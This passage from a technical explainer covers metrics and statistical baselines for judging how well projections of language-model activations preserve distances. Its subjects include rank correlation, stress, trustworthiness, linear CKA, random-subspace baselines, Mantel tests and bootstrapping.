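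| Principal components in | Pearson, all distances | Pearson, 50 nearest | Spearman, 50 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable model | 0.997 | 0.839 | 0.889 |
| Ocean and atmosphere model | 0.999 | 0.432 | 0.398 |

Pearson's correlation drops along with Spearman's, so the drop does not come from switching to ranks. Part of it comes from the narrower range of distances. The 50 shortest are similar to one another, so an error too small to notice across the whole sample can easily reorder them. The drop still matters to anyone who needs the nearest neighbours, as De Paepe and De Cruz did to find past weather that resembled a given day's.

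Averages can also hide how unevenly the errors are distributed. In the three-variable model, the median Spearman correlation for the 50 nearest neighbours was 0.986, well above the mean in the table. The order of the neighbours was preserved almost perfectly for most states but poorly for a minority. The worst errors were where the two wings of the model's butterfly-shaped cloud of states cross, because flattening the cloud put states from different wings next to each other.

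Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, adapted rank correlation to focus on near pairs. Their neighbourhood-weighted similarity analysis ranks all the distances as usual, giving ranks u and v for each pair, and then gives each pair a weight w:

Σw(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √[Σw(u − ū)² · Σw(v − v̄)²],

where ū and v̄ are the weighted averages. In the simplest version, w is 1 if either activation is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either space, and 0 otherwise. When k covers the whole sample, the result is ordinary Spearman's rho.

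They used this to compare 16 language models with one another on sentences from the web. The models' distances had an average correlation of about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, about 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 20% of the sentences, and about 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 0.5%. The models broadly agreed about which sentences were far apart but mostly disagreed about the order of the closest ones.

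The narrower range of distances probably explains some of this gap too, but the formula does not force local scores to be lower. Wu and Khosla constructed two examples with 20 points in five groups. Moving whole groups while keeping each one's internal arrangement gave a local score of 1.00 and a global score of 0.14. Shuffling the points within each group gave a local score of −0.16 and a global score of 0.93.

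Near neighbours in activation space are also not the same as sentences with related meanings. When Wu and Khosla compared the models on groups of 50 paraphrases of one sentence, the average correlation over all pairs in a group was 0.50, about the same as for a varied set of sentences. For groups of sentences that shared only their grammatical form, it was 0.33.

The same formula works for a layer and its projection. Plotting the score against k shows the scale at which a subspace starts to lose the original order.

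### Stress and the ratio of distances

Stress compares the distances themselves instead of their ranks. If d is a distance before projection and p the same distance afterwards,

stress = Σ(d − p)² / Σd².

Some authors include a square root in the definition of stress. A stress of 0 means all distances are unchanged. A projection never lengthens a distance, so its stress cannot exceed 1, although the stress of a map that stretches distances can.

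The main problem with stress is that it depends on overall scale. In *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) made three two-dimensional maps of the Iris dataset, a standard set of flower measurements. One method aimed to preserve distances, another to preserve neighbours, and the third placed the points at random. By enlarging or shrinking the maps, they produced all six possible rankings of the three methods, including some where the random map came first.

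For projections, the scale problem mostly penalises small subspaces. If a subspace shrinks every distance to exactly a tenth, it preserves all the relative distances perfectly but has a stress of 0.9², or 0.81. Smelser and colleagues therefore multiply all the projected distances by whichever single factor gives the lowest stress. Working out that factor gives

scale-normalised stress = 1 − (Σdp)² / (Σd² · Σp²),

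which is 0 in this example. Scale-normalised stress suits a target structure with meaningful units, such as years or kilometres, because it can detect that a ten-year gap is not twice a five-year gap even when the order is right. However, both versions square the errors, so long distances count most. The horizontal axis in the four-point example merged both pairs of close neighbours, and its stress is only 0.005.

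The ratio p/d gives short and long distances equal weight. Its mean measures the overall shrinkage, and its spread measures how unevenly the subspace shrinks pairs. For instance, projecting a cloud that spreads equally in 1,000 directions onto ten of them gives ratios with a mean of about 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. A ratio near zero means the pair has collapsed. However, ratios can vary widely even when the projection preserves the order of the distances, as it does when every pair is equally far apart in the discarded directions.

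### Who is still next to whom?

Neighbour overlap, the simplest local score, is the share of each activation's k nearest neighbours that remain among its k nearest after projection. Two unrelated lists of neighbours would still share k/(n − 1) of their entries on average, where n is the number of activations, so *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation* (2025) subtracts that amount. A score of 0 then means the overlap is no better than chance.

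Overlap treats a near miss and a gross error alike, a limitation that *ScaleMAP* (2026) addresses by also reporting two scores called trustworthiness and continuity. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours according to how far away they used to be. As *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) defines it,

T(k) = 1 − 2 / [nk(2n − 3k − 1)] · Σ(r − k).

The sum covers every activation that the projection moves into another's k nearest neighbours, and r is its rank in the original order of neighbours. When k is 10, an activation that was originally the 11th nearest adds 1 to the sum, and one that was 900th adds 890.

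Suppose there are 1,000 activations and k is 10. In one subspace, each activation keeps nine of its ten nearest neighbours, and the tenth is replaced by one that was originally its 900th nearest. This subspace has an overlap of 0.90 and a trustworthiness of 0.91. In another subspace, each activation's ten nearest neighbours are the ones that were originally its 11th to 20th nearest. This gives an overlap of 0 but a trustworthiness of 0.994.

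Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces swapped, so it penalises true neighbours according to how far down the list they fall. Each list has exactly k places, so every newcomer pushes out one true neighbour, and the two scores differ only in how far the newcomers and the lost neighbours move in rank. If the neighbour pushed out in the first subspace dropped only to 11th place, continuity would be 0.9999. Projection can easily produce this pattern because it can collapse two distant activations onto one point.

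Trustworthiness and continuity both run from 0 to 1, but a random arrangement scores about 0.5 when k is small compared with n. A trustworthiness of 0.75 is therefore about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

The best score to use depends on which kind of error would affect the conclusion.

| Question | Score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Are distances in the same order overall? | Spearman's rho over all pairs | Errors among near neighbours |
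| Are distances in the same order among near neighbours? | Neighbourhood-weighted rank correlation | Changes in how distant groups are arranged |
| Are relative lengths the same? | Scale-normalised stress | Errors in short distances |
| Do all pairs shrink by about the same factor? | Mean and spread of p/d | Whether the order changes |
| Does each activation have the same neighbours? | Neighbour overlap, minus chance | How far neighbours moved |
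| Have distant activations become neighbours? | Trustworthiness | How far true neighbours fell |
| Have true neighbours moved apart in the ranking? | Continuity | How far away false neighbours used to be |

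## Why can variance explained and distance preservation disagree?

Many papers report only the variance explained. This also describes distances, but only their average. One subspace can explain 99% of the variance and still scramble the order of nearly all the distances, while another can explain 9% and keep the order mostly intact.

### Variance is an average over pairs

The total variance of n activations is the sum of their squared distances from the mean activation, divided by n − 1. Breger and colleagues start from an identity that expresses it through pairs instead:

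total variance = Σ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum includes each pair once. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total variance is exactly half the average squared distance.

This follows from writing each difference xᵢ − xⱼ as (xᵢ − mean) − (xⱼ − mean), squaring it, and summing over all pairs. Each activation's squared distance from the mean appears n − 1 times, once for each other activation. Together, the cross terms add one more copy of each squared distance, because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. The total is therefore n times the sum of squared distances from the mean, which is n(n − 1) times the variance.

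The identity holds after projection too. In the toy example with points A to D, the squared distances add up to 135 before projection and 67 after it, so the projection keeps about half, the same as the variance explained. In general, a subspace that explains 90% of the variance loses exactly 10% of the summed squared distance. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the most variance possible for a subspace of its size, so it also keeps the largest possible average squared distance.

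The identity doesn't limit how unevenly the loss falls on individual pairs. In the example with two tight groups, E–F and G–H, the squared distances add up to 1,616. The horizontal axis keeps 1,600 of that, so it explains 99% of the variance. The missing 16 comes from four pairs, which lose 4 each. That loss is 1% of the squared distance for E–H but all of it for E–F.

Błasiok and Tsourakakis (2016) show in *ADAGIO* that PCA shortens the distance between any two activations by at most 2σ, where σ is the largest singular value it discards. This limit is too weak to stop near neighbours from merging. For n activations, σ is √(n − 1) times the standard deviation along the first discarded component. With 1,000 activations and a standard deviation of 1, the limit is about 63 units, although two activations typically differ by only about 1.4 along that component.

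Błasiok and Tsourakakis also measured the losses on nine datasets, each containing 140 to 900 time series of 500 to 1,000 numbers. With 20 principal components, PCA preserved most distances fairly well, but in most of the datasets it shrank some badly. It did best on the dataset whose variance was concentrated in the fewest directions.

### What a random projection guarantees

Random projections come with a guarantee for every pair, called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Take any n activations with d numbers each, and choose an error ε between 0 and 1. In the version that Breger and colleagues give, if k is at least 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3), then some k-dimensional subspace has a projection P with

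(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ (d/k)‖P(x − y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

for every pair of activations x and y. A subspace drawn at random very probably has this property if k is slightly larger.

The proof has three steps:

1. A random subspace favours no direction, so on average it keeps k/d of the squared length of any given difference. Multiplying by d/k undoes this shrinkage.
2. The share that it keeps varies from one random draw to the next, but less and less as k grows. When k is much smaller than d, the standard deviation is about √(2/k) of the mean, and the chance of an error above ε falls exponentially with k.
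3. The chance that any pair at all goes wrong is at most the sum of the chances for the separate pairs. The number of pairs grows only with n², so a k proportional to ln n is enough to make this sum small.

The required k does not depend on d, and going from a thousand activations to a million only doubles it. But guaranteeing that the distances between even 1,000 activations stay within 20% of their original values takes about 1,600 dimensions, more than BERT-large has. Allowing an error of 50% still takes about 330. In practice, random projections often do well with far fewer.

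*An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) notes that PCA gives the best average distortion, while the lemma bounds the worst case. Breger and colleagues argue that these two aims compete. If a projection satisfies the inequality above, the identity implies that it keeps between (1 − ε)k/d and (1 + ε)k/d of the variance. With 10 dimensions out of 50, that is around 20%, and PCA will usually keep more.

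They illustrated this with 100 points from a Gaussian distribution in 50 dimensions. They projected the points onto 10, 20, 30 and 40 principal components, and onto 10,000 random subspaces of each size. (The lemma guarantees nothing here, since 100 points require at least 111 dimensions even for the largest ε.) They then multiplied each projected squared distance by d/k and divided it by the original squared distance, so a perfect result would be a ratio of 1 for every pair.

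The random subspaces had average ratios close to 1, while PCA's was higher, and the gap widened as k shrank. PCA's ratios also varied more from pair to pair than those of the random subspaces with 10 dimensions, but less with 40. Breger and colleagues concluded that when both variance and relative distances matter, random projections are the better choice if k is well below d/2, and PCA is better if k is well above it.

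Much of this conflict comes from the factor d/k, which is right for random subspaces but not for PCA. Suppose all the activations lie in a 10-dimensional subspace of the 50-dimensional space. Ten principal components then preserve every distance exactly, but multiplying by d/k makes every squared distance five times too large, so the projection appears to preserve distances poorly. The rank correlation between the original and projected distances would still be 1, because the scaling doesn't change their order.

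In the Gaussian experiment, ten principal components keep roughly 43% of the variance of the 100 points, by a standard approximation for random data. Dividing each method's ratios by their mean gives a standard deviation of about 0.30 for PCA and about 0.39 for the random subspaces, which reverses the result for k = 10. But PCA's advantage comes only from fitting chance patterns in this sample, because the distribution has no preferred directions. On 100 new points, the same components would keep about 20% of the variance and do no better than a random subspace.

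Lim and Durrant (2017), in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction in Linear Time*, tested PCA with a fairer scaling factor, multiplying squared distances by the total variance divided by the variance kept. They cut a thousand patches of 50 by 50 pixels from each of 23 greyscale photographs, giving 2,500 numbers per patch, and projected them onto between 5 and 600 dimensions. With enough dimensions, PCA preserved distances better than all three random methods they tried. They expected the result to depend on how quickly the variance falls from one component to the next. It falls quickly in photographs but not at all in Breger and colleagues' Gaussian distribution.

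Błasiok and Tsourakakis also combined the two, using half of the available dimensions for principal components and the other half for random combinations of whatever the components left out. The random half gives an estimate of the distance lost between points that PCA merges. On the nine sets of time series, 10 components plus 10 random directions distorted distances much less than 20 components did.

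### A small error can still destroy the order

The lemma limits the error in each distance but does not guarantee that the distances keep their order. If the original distances differ from one another by less than the error, their order can change completely.

This is common in high dimensions. In a Gaussian cloud that spreads equally in d directions, the standard deviation of the squared distances between points is only √(2/d) times their mean. With 8,192 dimensions that is 1.6%, so a 20% error is many times larger than the differences that determine which pairs are closer.

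Sao (2026), in *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry*, demonstrated the problem by replacing each of 100 points from such a cloud with an unrelated random point in 1,024 dimensions. In 28 of 30 trials, every squared distance between the replacements was within 20% of the corresponding original. All 30 real projections passed the same test.

A real projection retains some information about distances, but possibly very little. For a cloud like this, the correlation between squared distances before and after projection is √(k/d), or 0.5 if the subspace has a quarter of the dimensions. Sao also projected 100 points from a million dimensions onto 2,000. In 99% of trials, all squared distances stayed within 15% of their original values, while the average Kendall's tau was at most 0.1. In this literature, "preserved" can therefore mean either that each distance changes little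 or that the distances keep their order, and a Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee of the first does little to ensure the second.

### How 9% of the variance can preserve most of the order

A subspace can explain little of the variance and still preserve distances well, because an amount common to all the distances adds to the variance but does not affect their order.

For Gaussian data, the effect has an exact formula. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal component (the i-th eigenvalue), and let S be the set of components that the subspace keeps.

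1. The difference between two activations along component i has a variance of 2λᵢ. Its square has a mean of 2λᵢ and a variance of 8λᵢ².
2. The components are independent, so their variances add up. The full squared distance has a variance of 8Σλᵢ² over all components, and the projected squared distance has a variance of 8Σλᵢ² over S.
3. The full squared distance is the projected one plus an independent remainder, so the covariance between the two is just the variance of the projected one.
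4. Dividing this covariance by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation between squared distances before and after projection:

r = √[Σλᵢ² over S / Σλᵢ² over all components].

The variance explained is Σλᵢ over S divided by Σλᵢ over all components. The measure of distance preservation differs only in squaring the eigenvalues and taking a square root, but the squaring gives large eigenvalues far more weight.

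Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 10 and 990 directions with a variance of 0.1 each. The strong direction explains 10/109, or 9%, of the variance, but the correlation between squared distances along it and squared distances in the full space is √(100/109.9), or about 0.95.

The 990 weak directions add about 198 to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of only 9. The strong direction adds only 20 on average, but its contribution is almost nothing for some pairs and more than 100 for one pair in 40. The strong direction therefore accounts for most of the differences between distances, even though the weak directions make up most of a typical distance.

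Spearman's rho, a rank correlation, is lower than Pearson's correlation in the example, at about 0.82. Half of the pairs have a squared distance below 9.1 along the strong direction, which is about the size of the random variation from the weak directions, so the order of these pairs is largely lost. This barely lowers Pearson's correlation because the few very long distances dominate it.

Many sets of eigenvalues fall between completely flat and dominated by one direction. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) describes the activations inside language models' feed-forward layers with a power law, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i to the power −α. A larger α concentrates the variance in fewer directions. For a Gaussian layer with 1,000 directions, the first ten components give the following values.

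| α | Variance explained | Correlation of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equal) | 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.998 |

With α = 1, the ten components reproduce the squared distances almost perfectly up to a constant, but a researcher who looked only at the variance explained might reject them because they miss 61% of the variance.

For the leading components, the correlation is at least the square root of the variance explained, because squaring the eigenvalues never reduces the largest ones' share. If the data are Gaussian, components that explain 90% of the variance therefore have a correlation of at least about 0.95. PCA is also the best method by this measure, since Sao proved that no other linear map to k dimensions retains a larger share of the variation in squared distances, even with an ideal nonlinear estimate computed from that map's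 output.

Some researchers use squared eigenvalues to choose the number of dimensions. *A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks* (2022), which maps networks by the distances between their predictions, reports "explained stress", defined as one minus the square root of the discarded share of the squared eigenvalues. For the layer with one strong direction, explained stress would be 0.70, compared with 0.09 for variance explained and 0.95 for the correlation. All three correctly summarize the same eigenvalues, so a claim that a subspace "captures 70% of the structure" is hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

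### Linear CKA gives the same value without the Gaussian assumption

Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, is a popular score for comparing two sets of activations for the same inputs. Put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input, and subtract the mean from each column. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* defines the score as

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

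where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1. The paper introduced it to the study of neural networks as a way to compare separately trained ones. In ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights, linear CKA matched layers to their counterparts with 99.3% accuracy. Linear regression managed 45.4%.

Now let Y be the projection of X onto a set S of its own principal components. The numerator is then Σλᵢ² over S. In the denominator, the first factor is the square root of Σλᵢ² over all components and the second is the square root of Σλᵢ² over S. The result is

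CKA = √[Σλᵢ² over S / Σλᵢ² over all components],

which is the formula from the Gaussian case. This derivation does not assume anything about the distribution, so linear CKA has this value for any activations and any set of their principal components.

This agreement is expected, because linear CKA itself compares distance matrices. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that linear CKA equals the cosine similarity between the two matrices of squared distances after each is centered. Centering subtracts the row mean and the column mean from every entry and adds back the overall mean. The cosine similarity is then the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two centered matrices' Frobenius norms.

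Without the subtraction, two unrelated matrices look similar because squared distances are never negative. Williams notes that the uncentred score cannot go below 1/3 for any three points in a plane, even for arrangements whose linear CKA is 0.

Williams leaves out versions that use rank correlation because they are hard to analyse mathematically, but they can give very different results. In the example with two tight groups, the horizontal axis has a linear CKA of 0.99995 and a Spearman's rho of 0.87. Linear CKA is also at least the square root of the fraction of variance explained by the leading components. If they explain 99% of the variance, linear CKA is at least 0.995, so a researcher can't use it to detect that the subspace has lost something.

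The problem is worst when one component accounts for most of the variance. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) points out that when the first component explains nearly all the variance in both sets of activations, linear CKA measures little besides whether the two first components agree. If the subspace includes a layer's first component, the layer and its projection share it, so the score is close to 1 regardless of how well the subspace captures the other components. In the networks the paper examined, a few inputs dominated the first component.

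### Outliers, clusters and long tails

A few extreme inputs can produce the largest mismatch. Suppose 999 activations form a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,000 directions, and one more activation lies 10,000 units away. The line towards this outlier explains 99% of the variance, and its linear CKA with the full space and the Pearson correlation of squared distances both round to 1.

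But only 999 of the 499,500 pairs include the outlier. For the other 99.8%, the line is one of a thousand directions, and Spearman's rho over all pairs is about 0.03. Without the outlier, the same line would explain 0.1% of the variance.

In the earlier example, one coordinate had a standard deviation of 100 and the other 999 had a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate explained less of the variance, 91%, but had a rho above 0.99. Its variance came from all the inputs, so it helped to determine nearly every distance. Variance explained does not distinguish between the two cases.

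This happens in real language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, again because of oversized coordinates. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% without the first token, so removing it is not a reliable fix.

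Sparse autoencoders rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. That component holds nearly all of the variance in this layer, so by the identity it also accounts for nearly all of the summed squared distance. A subspace that contains the first component will score very high on variance explained even if it contains nothing else of interest.

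Clusters cause a milder version of the same mismatch, as in the example with two tight groups. When groups are equal in size, losing the differences within them lowers the rank correlation less as the number of groups grows. With two groups, about half of the pairs lie within a group, so rho can fall to about 0.875, the earlier figure for shuffling the shorter half of the distances. With ten groups, only a tenth of the pairs do, and rho can stay at 0.999. Variance explained and rho then agree, but both are misleading about near neighbours.

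A subspace can also explain little variance but preserve distances well. This requires a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that contribute about the same amount to every distance. The strong directions must also vary across most of the inputs. If a handful of extreme tokens produce them, the formula still gives a high value, but the subspace doesn't preserve the order of most distances. Removing the activations furthest from the mean and recomputing the variance explained is a simple way to check for this. If the variance explained falls sharply, as it did in Llama-3.1-8B, the original value came mostly from those few activations.

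## What should a preservation score be compared with?

A Spearman's rho of 0.8 between the distances before and after projection may be close to the best possible score, or it may be lower than the score of a random subspace. Which is true depends on how many dimensions the subspace has and how the layer's variance is spread across directions. To interpret the score, a researcher needs scores from other subspaces of the same layer.

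### Random subspaces of the same size

To draw a random subspace, a researcher fills a d × k matrix with independent Gaussian numbers, then turns the columns into perpendicular vectors of length 1. This method favours no direction. In the unembedding experiments, Xu reported each result as a ratio to the average for eight such subspaces.

If a layer's activations are Gaussian with the same variance in all d directions, the eigenvalue formula for the correlation of squared distances reduces to √(k/d) for any k of those directions. For any 20 directions out of 1,000, the correlation is 0.14.

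Random subspaces can score far higher when a few directions dominate. In the earlier layer, one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 999 have a standard deviation of 1. A random 20-dimensional subspace keeps about 2% of the large coordinate's variance of 10,000, which is 200. The other coordinates together contribute only about 20, or 1 along each of the 20 directions. The large coordinate therefore still accounts for most of the projected distances, and their correlation with the original distances is about 0.99.

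For layers between these extremes, and for k well below d, the correlation is roughly √(k/(k + D)), where

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

is the effective number of directions that share the variance. D equals d when all the variances are equal. It is only 34 in a layer with 1,000 directions whose variances fall as 1/i.

### The top principal components

In Gaussian data, the first k principal components give the highest correlation any k directions can reach, so they show how well a subspace of that size could do. For rho, or for real activations, another subspace may score higher, so the principal components are only a benchmark. The table gives approximate correlations for the layer whose variances fall as 1/i.

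| Dimensions | Random subspace | Top principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In this layer, a score of 0.8 is good for a learned subspace with five dimensions but worse than chance for one with 100.

A learned subspace may also beat the random ones only because it includes one or two leading components. Removing those components from all the activations and repeating the comparison would show whether this is so. Xu removed the 16 largest or most variable coordinates, and the effect remained. Xu also ran the same comparison on the directions of largest variance and found a far smaller effect. Large variance therefore did not explain the original result.

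### Shuffled labels

A supervised probe needs a further baseline, because the fitting method may favour some directions whatever the labels are. To measure this, a researcher shuffles the training labels, fits the probe again from scratch, and scores the new subspace on the same held-out activations. (Syntax probes have a similar control that uses random trees.)

Fitting a regression to shuffled labels does not produce uniformly random directions. Ridge regression penalises large weights, and when the penalty is strong, the fitted direction is roughly a sum of the activations weighted by their labels. Even with meaningless labels, it therefore tends to favour directions along which the layer's activations vary most. Ordinary least squares has no penalty and divides by the variance along each direction, so it tends to favour those along which they vary least.

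In the same 1/i layer, a single direction fitted to shuffled labels has an average correlation with the full space's squared distances of about 0.47 under strong ridge regression and less than 0.01 under ordinary least squares. A uniformly random direction averages about 0.15. If a real probe fitted with strong ridge regression scored 0.5, it would score well above a random direction, but its labels would have contributed almost nothing to the score.

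### Why a large z-score can go with a small difference

A z-score expresses the gap between a learned subspace and the random ones in standard deviations. The researcher scores, say, 200 random subspaces on the same held-out activations, takes the mean m and standard deviation s of their scores, and computes

z = (score of the learned subspace − m) / s.

When s is tiny, z can be large even if the difference in correlation is small. Suppose a Gaussian layer has 1,000 directions, and the 20 directions in the learned subspace each have 14% more variance than the rest. The learned subspace then has a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.14 for random subspaces. With 1,000 inputs, s is about 0.016 and z is about 1.2. With 100,000 inputs, s falls to about 0.0016 and z rises to about 12, although the difference is still only 0.02.

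Drawing more random subspaces does not have this effect, because it only makes the estimates of m and s more precise. Xu's earlier paper on model scale reports peak z-scores of 9 to 24 against random subspaces. These scores rule out chance but do not measure the size of the difference.

A very large z also suggests more certainty than 200 random subspaces can provide. A safer p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1), where K is the number of random subspaces and b is how many of them score at least as high as the learned one. With K = 200, this p-value cannot go below about 0.005.

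*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proposes an effect size to report alongside the p-value. The authors shuffle the inputs to get chance scores and set τ to the score that only 5% of these exceed. The effect size is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ. The formula works equally well with chance scores from random subspaces. A rho of 0.8 becomes 0.5 if τ is 0.6, and 0.09 if τ is 0.78.

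### Pairs are not independent

Most statistical software prints a p-value next to Spearman's rho. For distance matrices this p-value is wrong, because it treats every pair as an independent observation, even though each of the n activations appears in n − 1 pairs.

For two unrelated Gaussian sets of activations on n inputs, the correlation between their squared distances has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, or 0.016 for 1,000 inputs. The usual formula gives 0.0014 because it treats the half a million pairs of inputs as independent, when they are equivalent to only about 4,000 independent observations. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore less than one standard error from zero, but the usual formula would put it at seven.

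The Mantel test avoids this problem by shuffling inputs instead of pairs. Nathan Mantel introduced it in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, describe the procedure, which for rank correlation works like this:

1. Compute both distance matrices and the rho between them.
2. Put the inputs of one matrix in a random order, moving each input's row and column together.
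3. Compute rho again between the shuffled matrix and the other one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Compute the p-value (b + 1)/(K + 1), where K is now the number of shuffles and b the number that gave a rho at least as high as the original.

Moving rows and columns together keeps the geometry of each set intact and breaks only the link between them.

The Mantel test is suitable for comparing a layer with a target structure, such as the distances between cities, but not for comparing a layer with its own projection. In the second case, the two distance matrices are related from the start, so almost any subspace will pass with enough inputs. Even for separate systems, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) calls a score above zero "a low bar", because physically similar inputs tend to be close together in every representation.

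The test also assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis any order is as likely as any other. Guillot and Rousset simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map. With 50 locations and the strongest smoothness they tried, the false positive rate was 25% to 40% instead of the intended 5%. With 200 locations, it reached 55%. A variant meant to control for geographical distance did not solve the problem.

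Tokens from one document are not independent samples, since they share a topic and a style. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples require restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping. A simpler option is to take one token from each document, as Xu did.

Shuffling is also useful for scores whose chance level is not zero. Spearman's rho over distinct pairs averages exactly zero across all possible shuffles, but linear CKA between two unrelated Gaussian sets is about d/(n + d), where d is the number of values per activation and n is the number of inputs. With d = 4,096 and n = 1,024, this is 0.8.

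Correcting for chance affected the evidence for a well-known claim that language and vision models grow more alike as they improve. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between a pair's linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

### Bootstrapping over inputs

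The Mantel test gives a p-value but no margin of error. The bootstrap provides one by imitating what would happen with a new sample of inputs:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the n held-out ones, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Build both distance matrices for this new sample.
3. Leave out any pair that consists of an input and its own copy. Both distances are zero, so these pairs would inflate the score.
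4. Compute the score.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate confidence interval.

A researcher can compare a learned subspace with principal components by scoring both on each new sample and recording the difference. Unusual inputs often raise or lower both scores together, so the interval for the difference can be much narrower than the separate intervals for the two scores suggest.

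In simulations of brain scans, Schütt and colleagues found that this method estimated the uncertainty accurately with about 40 or more stimuli, and overestimated it with fewer. To test what happens when researchers ignore the choice of stimuli, they made two brain models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then simulated experiments that each used a smaller sample. Tests that allowed only for differences between people found a false winner up to 60% of the time, and adding people made this worse. Tests that also resampled the stimuli kept the rate below 5%.

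A researcher makes the same kind of mistake with language models by averaging over many training runs or random subspaces but using only one set of sentences. The average may be very precise for those sentences but wrong for others.

The steps above keep the subspace fixed, so the interval applies only to that subspace. To include the uncertainty from fitting, the researcher has to refit the subspace within each new sample, keeping all copies of an input on the same side of the split between fitting and testing.

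### Held-out scores, and choosing the best of many

The baselines, including the principal components, need the same held-out evaluation as the learned subspace.

When inputs are scarce, cross-validation lets researchers use each one for both fitting and testing. They divide the inputs into, say, five groups, fit the subspace on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. Each test includes only pairs within one group, so pairs of inputs from different groups are never scored. With 1,000 inputs, the five tests cover only 99,500 of the 499,500 pairs, so the average score depends on how the inputs were divided. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by repeating the procedure at least once with different groups.

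Picking the best layer after seeing the scores also inflates the result. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models with unrelated layers and recorded the highest linear CKA between any layer of one and any layer of the other. This maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. They correct for this by applying each shuffle to every layer, taking the maximum again, and comparing the original maximum with the shuffled ones. Another remedy is to choose the layer on one set of inputs and report its score on a different set.

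A researcher can also reach almost any target score by adding dimensions, because scores usually climb towards 1 as a subspace grows. It is better to plot the score against the number of dimensions, k, for the learned subspace, the principal components and the random subspaces together. In the 1/i layer, the gap between the principal components and the random subspaces shrinks from 0.59 at five dimensions to about 0.02 at 500, which leaves little room for a learned subspace to stand out.

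### Is the full space the right reference?

All these comparisons treat the distances in the full space as correct. Breger and colleagues point out that preserving distances makes sense only if the original distances are accurate. They prefer PCA to random projections for very noisy data.

In *Adaptive Sparsity-Aware Projection-Assisted Spectral Embedding*, Hu, Ding and Kang (2026) simulated data for which they knew the correct distances. They placed 1,000 points on two nested spheres within a three-dimensional subspace of a 10,000-dimensional space, then added independent noise to all 10,000 coordinates. Their method, SPASE, starts from a fixed set of perpendicular directions, estimates the noise variance from the weakest ones, and keeps those whose variance is at least 1.5 times that estimate.

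They fitted each subspace on training points and compared the squared distances between test points with the noise-free ones. These are the average relative errors at the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate:

| Projection | Relative error |
|---|---|
| None | 224.24 |
| Random | 0.833 |
| Principal components | 0.488 |
| SPASE | 0.313 |
| True signal space | 0.276 |

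The errors in the first two rows can mislead. In the full space, noise adds about 5,000 to every squared distance, while the noise-free squared distances average only 17. This constant causes almost all of the error of 224 but does not affect the order of the distances. The random subspaces look much better than they are, because a method that returned zero for every pair would have an error of just 1. These subspaces typically had about 11 dimensions out of 10,000 and retained almost none of the signal.

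Correlations are easier to interpret, and they follow from the simulation's settings. Squared distances in the full space have a correlation of only about 0.20 with the noise-free distances, so the noise scrambles their order. Squared distances in the true signal space have a correlation of about 0.92 with the noise-free distances, but only 0.22 with those in the full space. A researcher who used the noisy full-space distances as the reference would conclude that the best subspace preserved very little, although random three-dimensional subspaces would score only about 0.02.

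The noise also hurt classification. When Hu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two spheres apart, it was right 99.27% of the time with SPASE and 50.38% without any projection, which is no better than guessing. These simulations favour SPASE because its starting directions were the ones that generated the signal, but accuracy was still above 97% with three other sets of starting directions.

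A trained network adds no random noise of this kind to its activations. But activations vary for many reasons that are irrelevant to a given question, such as the wording around a noun when the question is about the noun's meaning. Researchers can estimate the effect of this variation by recording the activations for each input twice, in different contexts. They then compare the second set's full-space distances with the first set's full-space distances and with the first set's subspace distances.

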